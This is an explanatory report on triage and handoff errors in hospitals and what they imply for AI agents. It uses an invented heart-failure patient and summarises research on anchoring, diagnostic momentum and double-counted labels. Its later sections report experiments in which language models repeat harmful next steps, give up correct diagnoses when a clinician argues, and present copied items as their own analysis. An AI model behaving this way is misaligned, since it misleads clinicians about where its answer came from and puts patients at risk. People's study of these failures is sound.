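# What clinical handoff and triage error research implies for AI agents in hospitals

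## Triage, handoffs and AI agents: the background

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does this soon after a patient arrives, based on a short conversation and vital signs. A handoff is the transfer of a patient's information, and of responsibility for the patient, from one clinician, team or system to another. The recipient starts from an inherited history, an incomplete account of the case that usually contains other people's labels and conclusions.

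Hospitals have begun to place AI agents at some of the same points. These agents run on language models, which are trained on text and can read a case and write an answer. An agent that takes over a patient's care midway is in much the same position as a doctor starting a night shift, because someone else has already decided what the problem is, and may be wrong.

### One patient, four accounts

In an invented case, an 82-year-old woman with known heart failure comes in short of breath because of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. Breathlessness is also common in heart failure, because the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can back up into the lungs. But she spent most of the past week in bed after a fall and her left calf aches, which both point to a clot.

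The triage nurse writes "short of breath, history of CHF" (congestive heart failure). The patient's daughter mentions that her mother has spent a week in bed, but the waiting room is full and the nurse does not record it. The emergency physician reads the note before meeting the patient, orders a chest X-ray and a blood test for heart strain, and gives a diuretic, a drug that clears excess fluid. The blood test result is high, which is consistent with long-standing heart failure but can also result from a clot in the lung. The patient mentions her calf, and the physician looks at it, finds little and does not record it.

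At the end of a shift, a physician tells the doctor taking over that a patient has a flare-up of congestive heart failure, has had her diuretic and is waiting for a ward bed. The second doctor, who has not examined her, writes an admission summary headed "acute heart failure". The ward team copies that heading into its daily note, and the doctor covering the ward overnight reads only the heading.

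The nurse's note is accurate, and nobody in this chain invents a symptom or a test result. But the patient's "history of CHF" becomes a current diagnosis of "acute heart failure" without any test to rule out the other explanations. Nobody orders the CT scan of the lung arteries that would show the clot. Hospitals use structured handoff formats such as I-PASS to reduce this kind of information loss.

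### The Emergency Severity Index

The nurse also gave her a number. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale that runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The nurse works through four questions in order:

- A. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing? If so, level 1.
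- B. Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
- C. How many different kinds of resource will the patient need before the department can admit, discharge or transfer them? None gives level 5, one gives level 4, two or more give level 3. All laboratory tests together count as one resource, and an X-ray counts as another.
- D. Are the vital signs high-risk? For an adult that means a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or a blood oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders the level and may raise it.

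The invented patient's triage level depends on question B. Breathlessness in someone with heart failure can look like a familiar flare-up, but breathlessness with a sore calf after a week in bed is plainly high-risk. In research cited by the Emergency Nurses Association, nurses' accuracy at this step was about 43%. Her nurse answers no, counts blood tests, an X-ray and an intravenous drug, and arrives at level 3. At question D, her breathing rate of 22 is above the threshold. Her pulse of 96 is below the threshold, but she takes a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, and the handbook warns that age and regular medication can make an older patient's vital signs look less abnormal. The nurse attributes the fast breathing to heart failure and keeps her at level 3.

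Her ESI level of 3 is less reassuring because of her age. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, analyzed 418,025 emergency stays at one US academic center from 2011 to 2019. Patients aged 80 and over died or went to intensive care within a day about twice as often as expected from the rates for patients aged 18 to 64 with the same ESI levels.

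A nurse can amend the ESI level while the patient waits, but the scale's designers did not mean it to convey changes after a physician or other provider has seen the patient. An "ESI 3" read on the ward that night may therefore no longer describe the patient's condition.

### Under-triage, over-triage and what they cost

Under-triage means giving a patient a lower urgency than the condition warrants, and over-triage means giving a higher one. The best current figure for how often they happen comes from Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023). In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, they ran an algorithm over the records of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 California emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. It classed 32.2% of the visits as mis-triaged, with 3.3% under-triaged and 28.9% over-triaged. The nurses had triaged these patients using version 4 of the index. Version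 5 has since replaced it, but the decision steps are largely unchanged.

The algorithm judged each triage level by the care the patient went on to receive. A level 3 patient who later needed a critical intervention, such as breathing support through a mask, counted as under-triaged. A level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resource counted as over-triaged. This method judges nurses on information they could not have had at triage, and many of the mismatches are minor. When Sax and colleagues counted only the more serious ones, under-triage fell to roughly 1% of all visits and over-triage to 7%.

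Those low percentages partly reflect how few emergency patients are critically ill. But the assigned level identified only 66% of the patients who were. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025) pooled 27 studies and found a higher figure, about 80%, counting patients as critically ill if they died or were admitted to intensive care. Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* that the field has no agreed standard for judging triage accuracy; published mis-triage rates range from 14.5% to 33%.

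Scoring triage by the care that followed also cannot detect an error that all later caregivers also make. If nobody recognizes the clot in the woman in bed 12, and she goes up to the ward without any critical intervention, the California algorithm marks her level 3 as correct.

In *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, under-triaged high-acuity patients waited 8 minutes longer for care than correctly triaged ones. Over-triaged low-acuity patients waited 3 minutes longer and spent an extra 42 minutes in the department, occupying space that sicker patients may need.

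Averages over millions of visits don't show what happens to the patients for whom time matters most. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies and classed 36.7% as under-triaged. Among patients with a type of bleed around the brain who received blood-pressure drugs, the order came 33 minutes later for under-triaged patients than for correctly triaged ones. For patients with a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, that delay was about 18 minutes, and under-triaged patients waited 64 minutes longer for transfer or admission.

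For the third emergency, a major heart attack, under-triage made almost no difference. All 21 departments had a protocol for triage nurses to get a rapid electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), and the researchers think this protocol mattered more than the triage level. Pulmonary embolism was not one of the three conditions. Every patient in the study had the right diagnosis by the time they left the emergency department, so the study did not measure delays for people like the invented patient, whose diagnosis is still wrong when she reaches the ward.

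### Anchoring, premature closure and diagnostic momentum

Three terms from research on diagnostic error describe what went wrong after triage.

Anchoring is giving too much weight to early information and adjusting too little to what comes later. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* illustrates it with a clinician who mistakes a torn aorta for a heart attack and cannot use conflicting findings to revise the diagnosis. The invented patient's physician has already read "history of CHF", so the sore calf barely changes the physician's estimate.

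Premature closure is settling on a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information or considering alternatives. *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* attributes a high proportion of missed diagnoses to it and summarizes it with the maxim "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops." Here the physician starts the diuretic without listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms (a differential diagnosis), and so never considers the one that calls for a CT scan.

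Diagnostic momentum occurs when a tentative diagnosis comes to be treated as established as it passes from person to person or note to note. In this patient, "history of CHF" becomes "CHF flare-up" and then "acute heart failure", with no new evidence after the physician's first tests.

Anchoring and premature closure overlap, and researchers disagree about how they relate. UCSF CODEX's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence* lists both as cognitive biases. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, a report on a randomized experiment, treats premature closure as a consequence of an early misleading cue, which makes the physician confident enough to stop looking. The students in that experiment spent less time on a case only when the misleading information came early. If the cue causes the error, it makes sense to keep it from the next reader, but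 if the cause is stopping too soon, a prompt to consider alternatives might be enough. Diagnostic momentum differs from both because it needs a chain of people, each of whom can act reasonably on what the last one wrote.

### What a triage agent is

A triage agent is a language model, connected to records, tools or a telephone line, that gathers information and assigns or recommends an urgency or a next step. The model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, and text outside it has no effect on the answer. Tools let the model search the record, fetch a laboratory result, question the patient or draft an order. Stored memory is text that the system saves from earlier work and later loads into the window.

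*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) ranks medical language models by what they are allowed to do. Models at the lowest level explain medicine in general terms, those at the second extract and summarize information from records, and those at the third make recommendations. At the top are supervised agents, which plan and use tools. Such an agent might assemble a patient's earlier results, draft an order and queue it for a clinician to sign. According to the paper, each level inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below it, so an agent that recommends how urgently a patient needs care can be misled by any omission in the summary it worked from.

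Hospitals have used statistical risk scores, a simpler kind of software, for longer. A risk score takes a fixed set of inputs, such as age, pulse and oxygen saturation, and returns one number, such as the estimated chance that a patient will need intensive care. These models rank patients well. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and obtained an area under the curve of 0.874. This means that if we randomly pick one patient who deteriorates and one who does not, the model gives the first a higher risk about 87% of the time. Using assumed thresholds, they also projected that such tools might prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, while adding 45 to 120 false alarms. They found no proof that the tools improve patients' outcomes.

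A wrong label can mislead a risk score only if the label is one of its inputs. An agent is more vulnerable because it reads the narrative and also decides what to look up next. Given "history of CHF", it might fetch the last heart ultrasound and the list of diuretics but never ask about the patient's legs. The label would then have affected both what evidence the agent gathered and how it interpreted that evidence. Unlike a fixed score, however, an agent can ask the question that the nurse left out of the note.

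### Three kinds of inherited history

An agent that takes over the woman in bed 12 could start from a clinician's note, such as the nurse's line or the admission summary. The clinician who wrote it met the patient, or spoke to someone who had, and is usually still reachable. But the note leaves things out, because a busy clinician writes down what seems relevant to the diagnosis they already have in mind.

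An AI agent could start from a note by another AI system, such as a tool that condenses the chart before admission. That note may be fluent and look complete without being based on any examination of the patient. Ye and colleagues report that software for extracting facts from clinical notes often misses negations, so "no chest pain" can be recorded as chest pain. They add that language models sometimes blend several sources in a way that hides a statement's provenance, meaning where it came from, who made it and when.

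The third possibility is the agent's own earlier summary. An agent that follows a patient for hours can fill its context window, and the usual remedy is to have the model summarize its work so far and continue from the summary. If the 4 p.m. summary reads "CHF flare-up, diuretic given", then at 10 p.m. the agent has only that line, with no mention of the calf, unless it goes back to the original entries. Its own guess now appears alongside laboratory values and looks much like them. These possibilities can also combine, as when the agent summarizes an AI-written note that itself condensed the nurse's.

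### Where the evidence comes from

Most evidence on how language models handle such cases comes from written cases. The other main source is old patient records, and little evidence comes from agents working in hospitals. Ye and colleagues found that most medical benchmarks consist of questions and answers, a format that can hide unsafe reasoning and missing context.

Sibilio and colleagues raise a related problem with studies of human triage. The information in a written case has already been selected and arranged to let the reader choose a triage level, whereas a nurse at the desk has to gather it. A written case about the invented patient would probably mention the week in bed and the sore calf, so a model could use those details to score full marks without showing that it would have asked about them. Old records have a different fault. If the hospital never found the clot, a test based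 on its record would treat heart failure as the right answer.

Work on AI agents with live patients is at an early stage. Hughes reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (2026) that the institute is extending a telephone agent to all eight of its sites. In *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*, Duke University School of Medicine announced a program to test agents in cardiovascular care, particularly for people with heart failure.

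## How an early label steers physicians

Triage nurses sometimes write a suspected cause next to the symptom, as the invented patient's nurse did with "short of breath, history of CHF". *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) tested whether this changes what physicians do next, using the same two conditions, heart failure and pulmonary embolism.

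The study covered 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018 by patients who had already been diagnosed with congestive heart failure and came in short of breath. In 4.1% of the visits, the triage nurse mentioned heart failure in the reason for the visit, for example as "SOB/CHF". The physician could find the diagnosis in the patient's records whether or not the nurse mentioned it.

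Ly and colleagues excluded patients in hospice care and those who had recently filled a prescription for a blood thinner. They compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for factors including age, earlier clots, recent cancer or surgery, fast pulse, low oxygen and the severity of the heart failure. Embolism tests included a chest CT scan, a leg ultrasound and D-dimer, a blood test for clots. The invented patient's blood test for heart strain was a BNP test.

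| Adjusted result | Label mentions heart failure | No mention | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time from arrival to that test | 90.4 min | 74.9 min | +15.5 min (5.7 to 25.3) |
| BNP test | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
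| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

When the label was present, physicians tested for embolism about a third less often and found fewer embolisms during the visit. Within 30 days, though, patients with and without the label had about the same rate of diagnosed embolism. Ly and colleagues conclude that the label delayed the diagnosis of clots that were already there.

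The counts behind that conclusion are small. Among 4,219 labeled visits, 43 patients had an embolism diagnosed within 30 days, and emergency physicians had found 2 of those embolisms. Among 97,699 unlabeled visits, the figures were 1,081 and 231. At the unlabeled group's rate, physicians would have found about nine embolisms in the labeled group. The evidence for missed diagnoses is therefore a difference of about seven patients, while the evidence for reduced testing is much stronger.

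Of the 891 embolisms that were diagnosed only after the emergency visit, 850 were in patients whose triage reason didn't mention heart failure, so that label can't explain most of the late diagnoses. Ly and colleagues think anchoring accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnosis.

### How much a label should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a label should move a physician. As Rottman and colleagues (2016) explain, the rule combines the probability of a disease before a test with the test's likelihood ratio, and it works the same way for symptoms. In odds form it is one multiplication:

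odds of embolism after reading the label = odds before × likelihood ratio of the label

The likelihood ratio is the share of patients with an embolism who have the label, divided by the share of patients without an embolism who have it. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and the label doesn't change the odds of an embolism. A physician who tests everyone above some level of risk should then test the same patients with or without the label.

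In the raw counts, the label appeared in 3.8% of patients with an embolism (43 of 1,124) and 4.1% of those without (4,176 of 100,794), which gives a rough likelihood ratio of 0.92. That would lower a risk of 1.1% to about 1.0%, too little to justify cutting tests by a third. But because only 43 patients with an embolism had the label, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.2. If the true ratio were near 0.7, the label would be mildly reassuring, and some drop in testing would be reasonable.

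### Counting the same evidence twice

A label can look like new evidence to the person who reads it even when it adds no information. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the odds of an embolism in a breathless patient like the woman in bed 12 are 1 to 10 before anyone considers her history, and that the physician tests anyone whose risk is above 2%. Her heart failure is another possible explanation for the breathlessness, so suppose it divides the odds by 4. The nurse writes "history of CHF" because of her heart failure, which the physician can also see in the chart.

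| What the reader counts | Multiply by | Odds of embolism | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness alone | | 1 to 10 | 9.1% |
| Her history of heart failure | 1/4 | 1 to 40 | 2.4% |
| The triage label, as if it were a new finding | 1/4 | 1 to 160 | 0.6% |
| The heading "acute heart failure", as if it were another | 1/4 | 1 to 640 | 0.2% |

The correct estimate is 2.4%, which is high enough for her to get a test. A physician who treats the nurse's label as an independent opinion arrives at 0.6% and does not order one. A ward doctor who also counts the admission heading as independent arrives at 0.2%, although nobody has learned anything new about her heart or lungs.

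If a sore calf after a week in bed multiplies the odds by 5, starting odds of 1 to 40 rise to 1 to 8, or 11%, but starting odds of 1 to 640 rise to only 1 to 128, or 0.8%. At 0.8%, the doctor covering the ward could hear about the calf, give it the right weight and still not order the scan.

The relevant likelihood ratio is therefore the label's ratio given what the recipient already knows. If the nurse based the label entirely on findings the recipient also has, that ratio is exactly 1, however strongly the findings point to heart failure. This is true for a physician and for a triage agent that reads both the label and the chart behind it.

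Double counting and anchoring are different mistakes that can produce the same answer. A physician who anchors on the patient's history, counting it once but multiplying by only 1.25 for the calf finding, arrives at odds of 1 to 32. So does a physician who double-counts the triage label and weighs the calf finding correctly. The first physician needs to give the new finding more weight, and the second needs to know where the label came from.

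### Objections to the Veterans Affairs study

In Ly and colleagues' data, the patients whose nurses mentioned heart failure differed from the others in ways that gave physicians reason to test them less for embolism. They had been in the hospital for heart failure more often in the past year, and fewer had a fast pulse (13.7%, against 21.2% of the others), low oxygen, or a recent cancer. Adjusting for these differences narrowed the testing gap only from 5.2 to 4.6 percentage points, and a smaller matched sample gave similar results.

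However, the records left out some of what physicians see, such as swelling in both legs, which suggests heart failure, or signs of a clot in one leg. They also left out what the nurse knew, such as a patient's repeated visits for flare-ups. If these unrecorded differences had made embolism much less likely in the labeled patients, those patients should have had fewer embolisms over the next 30 days. They did not, which is the best reply to this objection, though it again depends on those 43 cases.

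The physicians may also have reacted to the patient rather than the note. Someone who tells the nurse that their heart failure is acting up will probably tell the physician the same thing. Ly and colleagues could not rule this out. Diagnoses suggested by patients influenced physicians' decisions in an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, discussed in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026).

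In *The Hoofbeats of Zebras*, the physician Chuck Dinerstein points out that the study has no data on whether the later diagnoses harmed anyone, and no direct evidence that physicians failed to adjust to new information. The second point is fair, because some physicians may have treated the heart failure first, seen too little improvement and then looked for a clot. Dinerstein also notes that the time to a test depends partly on how busy the scanner is. But a busy scanner slows tests for both groups, so it does not easily explain why labeled patients waited longer.

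The 30-day count does not include undiagnosed embolisms. Since labeled patients got fewer tests in the emergency department, they probably had more undiagnosed clots, and their true rate may have been higher than the recorded one. That would make the drop in testing harder to defend. The count could also be too high, because Ly and colleagues assumed that an embolism found within 30 days was present at the visit. Some clots may have formed later, for instance during a hospital stay.

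More testing also has drawbacks, since a CT scan involves radiation and an injection of contrast dye. Across the whole sample, physicians tested 13.2% of patients and diagnosed an embolism in 0.23%, or about one diagnosis for every 57 patients tested. If the label caused the whole difference between the groups, removing it would mean testing about 31 more patients for each additional embolism found during the visit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a delayed diagnosis does, which the study did not measure.

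About 0.6% of tested patients with the label had an embolism diagnosed during the visit, compared with about 1.7% of tested patients without it. If the label had simply made physicians more selective, the rate should have been higher in the labeled group, because the patients they still tested would have been the likelier cases. The labeled group had only two diagnoses, so the difference may be chance. It could also mean that the label made physicians worse at choosing whom to test.

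### What experiments and later studies add

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect of an early label is anchoring. Classic anchoring experiments started from numbers, often arbitrary ones, rather than diagnostic labels. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) accept this criticism from two other researchers and agree that controlled experiments on diagnostic labels would be useful.

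Martínez and Martínez argue that a suggested diagnosis differs from an arbitrary number because it gives the physician a hypothesis. The physician may then look for evidence that supports it, which is confirmation bias. They propose checking whether clinicians order tests that could support the suggestion while neglecting those that could reveal an alternative, which would point to confirmation bias. The Veterans Affairs physicians showed this pattern, ordering more BNP tests and fewer embolism tests. The difference between anchoring and confirmation bias matters for debiasing training because a method that works on one may not work on the other.

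A controlled experiment with referral letters found a weaker effect. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (2022), Staal, Speelman and colleagues gave medical interns in Rotterdam six fictional letters from general practitioners. Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one and two gave only the main complaint. Among the 39 interns in the main analysis, average accuracy was 0.57 with a correct suggestion, 0.51 with a wrong one and 0.46 with none. Accuracy, confidence and time spent did not differ significantly between the three types of letter.

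The suggestions did shorten the interns' lists of possible diagnoses, from an average of 1.85 alternatives without a suggestion to 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one. A shorter list may do little harm in a written case, but in an emergency department, doctors may never test for a condition that isn't on their list. Staal and colleagues also suggest that interns reason more deliberately than experienced doctors, who rely more on recognizing patterns and may be easier to mislead.

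More recent work with emergency physicians does show an effect on diagnosis. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators of Clinical Reasoning*, Monick and colleagues (2025) varied the framing of a case and the time pressure on physicians. The framing affected whether physicians identified the diagnosis of interest, but the time pressure did not. If this holds in practice, giving physicians more time alone would not undo a misleading introduction.

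Messages from ambulance crews may influence the triage level. In *Early Identification of Sepsis by Emergency Medical Services* (2026), every sepsis patient whose crew had warned the hospital of a critically ill arrival received ESI level 1, while 80% of those who arrived without a warning received level 2. The study had only 12 sepsis patients. Crews also presumably call ahead for the sickest patients, so how ill the patients were may explain the difference.

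The triage level can then act as a label itself. In the California study of high-risk emergencies, Sax and colleagues found that physicians ordered a chest CT for patients with a torn aorta after 46 minutes if they were under-triaged and after 37 minutes if their level was correct. Here too, the under-triaged patients may simply have had less obvious symptoms.

### Labels that describe the person

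Remarks about a patient's character can also steer the person receiving a handoff. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) took recordings of real handoffs about Black patients at one hospital and made two versions of each. One kept wording that stereotyped, blamed or doubted the patient, and the other used neutral wording. They played three handoffs, each randomly biased or neutral, to 169 residents and senior medical students at two US academic centers, and asked one factual question about each handoff.

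In one case, a woman with diabetes had halved her insulin dose. The biased handoff added that she "never actually checked her blood glucose", while the neutral one said only that she had symptoms of low blood sugar. Across all the cases, trainees answered the factual question correctly 88% of the time after biased handoffs and 92% after neutral ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When the biased handoff blamed the patient, the figures were 77% and 93%, a statistically significant difference. When it expressed doubt, recall was slightly better than after the neutral version.

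The effect on attitudes was more consistent. On a scale from 8 to 40, where higher scores mean a more positive view of the patient, trainees averaged 22.9 after biased handoffs and 25.2 after neutral ones. When asked for their main takeaways, they included a biased or subjective remark after 53% of biased handoffs and 14% of neutral ones. Trainees who included such a remark answered the factual question correctly 85% of the time, compared with 93% for those who didn't.

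In the recall result for blame, some trainees may have missed the answer because the biased wording was less clear, not because it was unkind. The question about the woman with diabetes was what to do once her blood sugar fell far enough, and the answer was to let her eat. The biased handoff included the line "you can let her eat if she's bugging you", whereas the neutral one contained a plain instruction to order her a diet. The biased versions were also 16 seconds longer on average, and only 23% of the trainees invited took part. The study did not test whether the wording changed a diagnosis or treatment.

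Evidence from real patients suggests that labels of this kind can affect diagnosis. In *Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions*, Liberati, Kelly and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on whether doctors miss physical illness in people with a psychiatric diagnosis. Of the 15 studies that could separate errors in care from patients' delays in seeking it, 14 found a higher risk of error for people with mental health conditions. In one English study of patients with warning signs of colon cancer, the median time from first consultation to diagnosis was 224 days for those with a mental health condition and 126 days for the rest. But because these studies compare people with and without a mental health condition, they cannot isolate the effect of a label as directly as the Veterans Affairs study, where everyone had heart failure.

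### When following a label is right

Ignoring every label would also cause errors. A label deserves weight when it carries information the recipient does not have. Suppose the nurse had seen the invented patient twice that year with the same breathlessness, each time after the patient ran out of diuretics, and that this history halves the odds of an embolism. The correct odds would then be 1 to 80, or 1.2%, and skipping the test would be reasonable under the 2% rule.

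A label can also make up for a gap in the recipient's knowledge. One of the Rotterdam letters described a woman with a twisted ovary, which is easy to mistake for appendicitis. Six of the 12 interns who received the correct suggestion got the diagnosis right, compared with two of the 12 who received no suggestion. These groups are tiny, but in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) also report a benefit from early suggestions in a randomized trial with computer-simulated patients. Martínez and Martínez add that a starting point can improve judgment if it is a real base rate (how common a condition is among similar patients), because people tend to neglect that figure.

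Trust in a label should also depend on how often its source has been right, but people may not make that adjustment on their own. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (2012), participants judged a series of cases with suggested diagnoses. They accepted later suggestions just as readily whether the earlier ones had been right or wrong.

Ly and colleagues propose giving physicians the patient's symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. That would remove the misleading label, but also anything the nurse knew that isn't in the chart. A nurse could avoid both problems by writing down the reason for the label. For example, "short of breath, same as her last two flare-ups, out of diuretics since Monday" gives the physician new information to weigh and check with the patient, whereas "short of breath, CHF on chart" only repeats what the physician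 can already see.

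## How an early label steers language models

Ly and colleagues had to compare patients whose nurses happened to write different things. With a language model, researchers can run the same case repeatedly and change only what another clinician said about it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, did this with 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. They tested 21 variants of eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen, all released in 2024 or 2025. Most variants of the same model differ only in how much reasoning text they write before answering.

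Each variant worked through every case under three conditions:

- Alone: the model read the case and listed possible diagnoses and next steps.
- After expert reasoning: it also read a clinician's list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one, and the clinician's sensible next steps.
- After flawed reasoning: it read the same list without the correct diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose.

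In the second and third conditions, Lopez and colleagues instructed the model to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. They ran each combination 20 times because a model's answers vary from run to run.

On average, expert reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and flawed reasoning lowered it by 5.4 points. All 21 variants did better after expert reasoning. Flawed reasoning significantly hurt 14 of them, and the size of the loss varied widely.

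| Model | Change after flawed reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | −11.7 |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | −3.9 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5, higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, both settings | −0.7 to +0.2 |

More reasoning protected GPT-5 and Qwen3, but made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

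Part of the gain from expert reasoning comes from copying, because the expert's list contained the answer and a model could score by repeating it. The share of model answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 65.8% when the models answered alone to 93.5% after they read the list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lopez and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better reasoning.

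The researchers also showed GPT-4o reasoning that real clinicians had written about six other cases. The share of its answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. GPT-4o was among the most easily steered models, so other models would probably have changed their answers less.

This copying can lead to the double counting described earlier. If the invented patient's physician types "probably a CHF flare-up" and the model answers "heart failure" because of that note, the physician may count the answer as a second opinion. In this experiment, the copying was hard to see because the models presented the borrowed items as part of their own analysis.

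The 5.4-point loss may understate the effect of a wrong label. Lopez and colleagues removed the correct diagnosis from the list without replacing it, so the models received an incomplete list rather than a confident wrong answer such as "acute heart failure". Some models may also have been trained on the published cases, which would have helped them keep the correct diagnosis.

### Repeating harmful suggestions

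The flawed reasoning contained 246 next steps that could harm the patient. Clinicians sorted these by severity on a World Health Organization scale, from mild harm to death. For the woman in bed 12, such a step might be to continue the diuretic and skip the CT scan.

GPT-4o repeated 90.2% of the steps in the severe group and 77.8% of those in the death group. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 37.7% and 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 31.1% and 11.1%. Most variants repeated fewer of the more dangerous steps, but GPT-4o repeated severe steps about as often as mild ones.

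These percentages count a step if it appeared in even one of the 20 runs, and they include steps the model would sometimes have proposed on its own. Reading the flawed reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's average overlap with the harmful steps by at most about half a percentage point, so it would probably have proposed most of the harmful steps it repeated anyway. For GPT-4o, the same overlap rose by 34.2 points, which is strong evidence of steering. The percentages also imply that the death group contains only 27 steps. Many repeated steps appeared in only a minority of runs, so Lopez and colleagues tested majority voting as a filter.

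### Accepting corrections and resisting bad arguments

A model that ignored clinicians would not be misled by their mistakes, but they could not correct its own. Lopez and colleagues measured this trade-off by continuing the conversation. When the model's list of diagnoses included the correct one, they asked it to choose a single diagnosis. A simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

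The last column of the table below uses their figures for illustration. It assumes that the model and the clinician disagree, that one of them is right, and that each is right half the time.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong | Correct after the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 52% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 50% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 59% |
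| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 70% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 60% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 53% |

GPT-4o and LLaMA almost always ended up with the clinician's answer, so after an argument they were right about as often as the clinician, and asking them added nothing. The reasoning version of Qwen3 almost always kept its own answer, so arguing with it was pointless. GPT-5 without reasoning did best in this illustration because it switched much more often when the clinician was right than when the clinician was wrong.

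The ranking of the models depends on how often the clinician is right when clinician and model disagree. If the clinician is right in 80% of disagreements, GPT-4o and GPT-5 without reasoning are both correct about 80% of the time, and GPT-5 with reasoning is correct 40% of the time. If the clinician is right in 20%, GPT-4o drops to 22% and GPT-5 with reasoning reaches 80%. A hospital would need to know how often its clinicians are right when they overrule a model to judge which setting is safer. The comparison is also rough, because each model faced arguments only on the cases where its own answers qualified.

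In 20 of the 21 model variants, a plausible wrong diagnosis changed the answer more often than an implausible one. But GPT-4o still gave up the correct answer 78.5% of the time when the clinician argued for a diagnosis that no expert would have listed.

When a clinician suggested a wrong diagnosis, giving reasons for it made GPT-5 more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely. GPT-5, run without reasoning, abandoned the correct diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician simply asserted the wrong one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 42.9% and 73.9%. Headings in hospital notes usually state a diagnosis without giving reasons. The experiment did not test written notes, but if the pattern holds for them, "acute heart failure" with no explanation would be riskier for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than the same label with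 reasons.

### When relatives play down the symptoms

Labels can also change the urgency a model assigns to a case. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service two days after its launch in January 2026. Physicians wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier such as lack of insurance, and whether friends or relatives had played down the symptoms, which produced 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health had to answer each prompt with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

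The most widely reported result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That figure is 33 of 64 responses to two scenarios. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic, accounted for the other five. In the asthma scenario, ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs but discounted them because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a torn aorta, it chose the emergency department in all 128 responses.

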